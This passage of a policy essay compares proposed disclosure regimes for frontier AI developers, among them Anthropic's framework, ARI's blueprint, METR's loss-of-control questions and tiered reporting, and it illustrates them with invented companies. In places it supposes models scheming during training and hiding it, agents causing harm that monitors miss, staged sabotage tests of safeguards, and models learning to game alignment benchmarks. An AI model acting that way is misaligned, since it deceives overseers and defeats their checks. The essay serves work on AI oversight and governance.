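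### What the reform proposals would reveal

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give the public the most to read. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would publish a report at least every six months on the risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research.

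An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. It would publish a review assessing whether the reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were appropriate and important, and whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. It could also publish complaints about how the company behaved during the review. But each company would still choose its own tests, and the framework doesn't require reports to cover the same months, so comparisons would depend heavily on the evaluators' judgement, especially if different evaluators reviewed different companies.

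*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois's auditors will check only whether developers followed their frameworks. Checking whether the framework was good enough could catch Larkfield, the invented company that relied on a virology quiz, because a developer would have to explain why its tests were sufficient.

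Each quarter, developers would also file confidential figures on how far they had automated AI research. ARI modelled these filings on the reports that listed companies send to the US securities regulator. Developers would state how much computing power they devote to autonomous AI work and what share of its output people examine. Companies' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, would only supplement figures that an examiner can audit. Developers would have four business days to report any major change. The public would get summaries of one category of information, covering safety, evaluation and oversight, and a periodic report that combines the companies' figures.

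**METR's October 2026 approach** covers only the risk that people lose control of AI. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes asking three questions about each developer:

- What do internal incidents reveal about the models' aims, and could training have hidden evidence of something worse?
- Could AI agents inside the company do serious harm without anyone catching them?
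- How much is AI speeding up the company's research?

Tests on a finished model may not answer the first question, because the model could have schemed partway through training and then learned to hide it. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that a developer could check every saved copy from a training run and still give outsiders no reason to believe the result, because the evidence is private. METR also wants independent investigators to lead the inquiry into any serious incident caused by an AI agent, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

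If METR asked its three questions at every company, it could produce a very useful comparison. But companies can refuse to take part, and METR's list of 15 reports on models' abilities includes none on a model from Google, Meta or xAI. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said its goal was to judge whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk, which doesn't require ranking companies.

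Chan and colleagues' metrics would show how much AI research depends on AI and whether people can still oversee it. In one proposed experiment, a company tells an AI system to sabotage the company's research and records how often its safeguards catch the sabotage. Another metric tracks defects in AI-generated work, when they were found, and what kind of human review the work had received. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, which would show trends but couldn't distinguish Tarn from Wexley.

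**Tiered reporting** gives different readers different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments, other developers and independent experts all see evidence about risks, near misses and safeguards, but that only governments see details of how companies train their models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. The reports would include cases where a company's internal governance failed or the company didn't apply it.

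FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that developers announce each major new capability when they first observe it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. An anonymous announcement would warn the public about what AI can do, but it wouldn't help anyone judge which companies were handling it well.

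The table shows whether each proposal would reveal the facts that count against Wexley.

| Proposal | Weak monitoring | 72-second reviews | Overruled committee | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | If the evaluator asks | If the evaluator asks | If the evaluator asks | The public |
| ARI's blueprint | If examiners test it | Yes | If examiners ask | The government, with some public summaries |
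| METR's approach | Yes | Probably | Probably not | The public, after redactions |
| Chan and colleagues' metrics | Yes | Partly, through defects that reviewers missed | No | The company, auditors or the government |
| Kolt and colleagues' tiered reports | Only if Wexley knew and reported it | Perhaps | Yes | The government, other developers and experts |

None of the five would reliably give the public all three facts. But the five are compatible, so a law could require staged incidents, ARI's figures on human review and a record of when safety staff were overruled, and require that a short summary be published for each named company.

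Scores from common tests may be the easiest missing information to provide in the United States. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The center could run the same tests on all five companies' models and publish the scores.

### Objections to standard disclosures

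Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A rival could use a detailed breakdown of computing power to work out where a company expects its next advance, and an attacker could use a list of weaknesses. But most entries in the table would be dates, counts and percentages, which reveal much less than methods do. Knowing that Wexley's monitors miss most incidents might help an attacker, so the assessor could give the company a few months to fix the monitors before publishing the figure.

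Sam McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap applies to research speed, so a confidential review with a published conclusion may be the best available option there. Sharing secrets with reviewers is also risky. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect the information they receive according to its sensitivity.

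Companies could also game any fixed figure. For example, Wexley can report that people review 100 percent of its safety-critical code. ARI addresses this by asking whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess each piece of work properly. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. It would be worrying, for instance, if a company relied on AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were rising. Assessors can also change the staged incidents each time, so that a company can't train its monitors to catch a familiar set.

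Gathering this information would mainly take people's time. METR estimated in late 2025 that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, which is 1 percent of the annual revenue of a company at Anthropic's proposed $500 million threshold. Qualified people are harder to find than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. It therefore makes sense to start with facts that companies can compile with little work, such as headcount by team and changes to commitments, and save long investigations for serious incidents. Under ARI's plan, private assessors would take over part of the government's work only once there were enough qualified ones.

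A more basic objection is that nobody knows enough yet to set good standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on that benchmark.

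This is a strong argument against official risk scores, but a much weaker one against publishing facts. Recording that a company missed a deadline or overruled its safety committee doesn't require a mature science of AI risk. Cotra wants more of the evidence about risk to be public, since researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. ARI proposes that the regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle and never lower the level of protection. The ban on lowering protection guards against backsliding, but it might lead a regulator to keep a discredited test because dropping it would look like a concession.

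Outside assessors may be too close to the companies. METR relies on them for access. It also employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). The independence of Accenture, a consultancy, is more questionable. Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might not qualify under Anthropic's own June framework either, which would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer.

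Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. ARI proposes passing fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating assessors and capping the share of income that an assessor can get from one developer. The cap would have to be set carefully because the industry is so small. An assessor that earned equal amounts from six developers and had no other clients would get about 17 percent of its income from each, so a 10 percent cap would exclude it. In ARI's final phase, the developer would choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, the regulator would review the work. Using two assessors seems the best of these safeguards, because a lenient assessor would risk exposure in every assessment.

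Confidential reporting also requires a government that people can trust with the information. Kolt and colleagues wanted the agency that receives the reports to have good security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If an agency doesn't explain its decisions, outsiders can't tell whether it blocked a model because the developer was careless or out of favour. This is a real concern given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

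Both reform plans would limit the government's discretion. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to stop a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Anthropic suggests that an agency could be allowed to act only on listed violations, and says it should hold equally capable models to the same standards. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they wouldn't show the public how developers differ. To show that, the regulator would have to publish results for each named company, including whether it filed on time, whether examiners confirmed its figures and where it fell short of the minimum standard. A simple pass or fail could become as uninformative as San Diego's restaurant grades.
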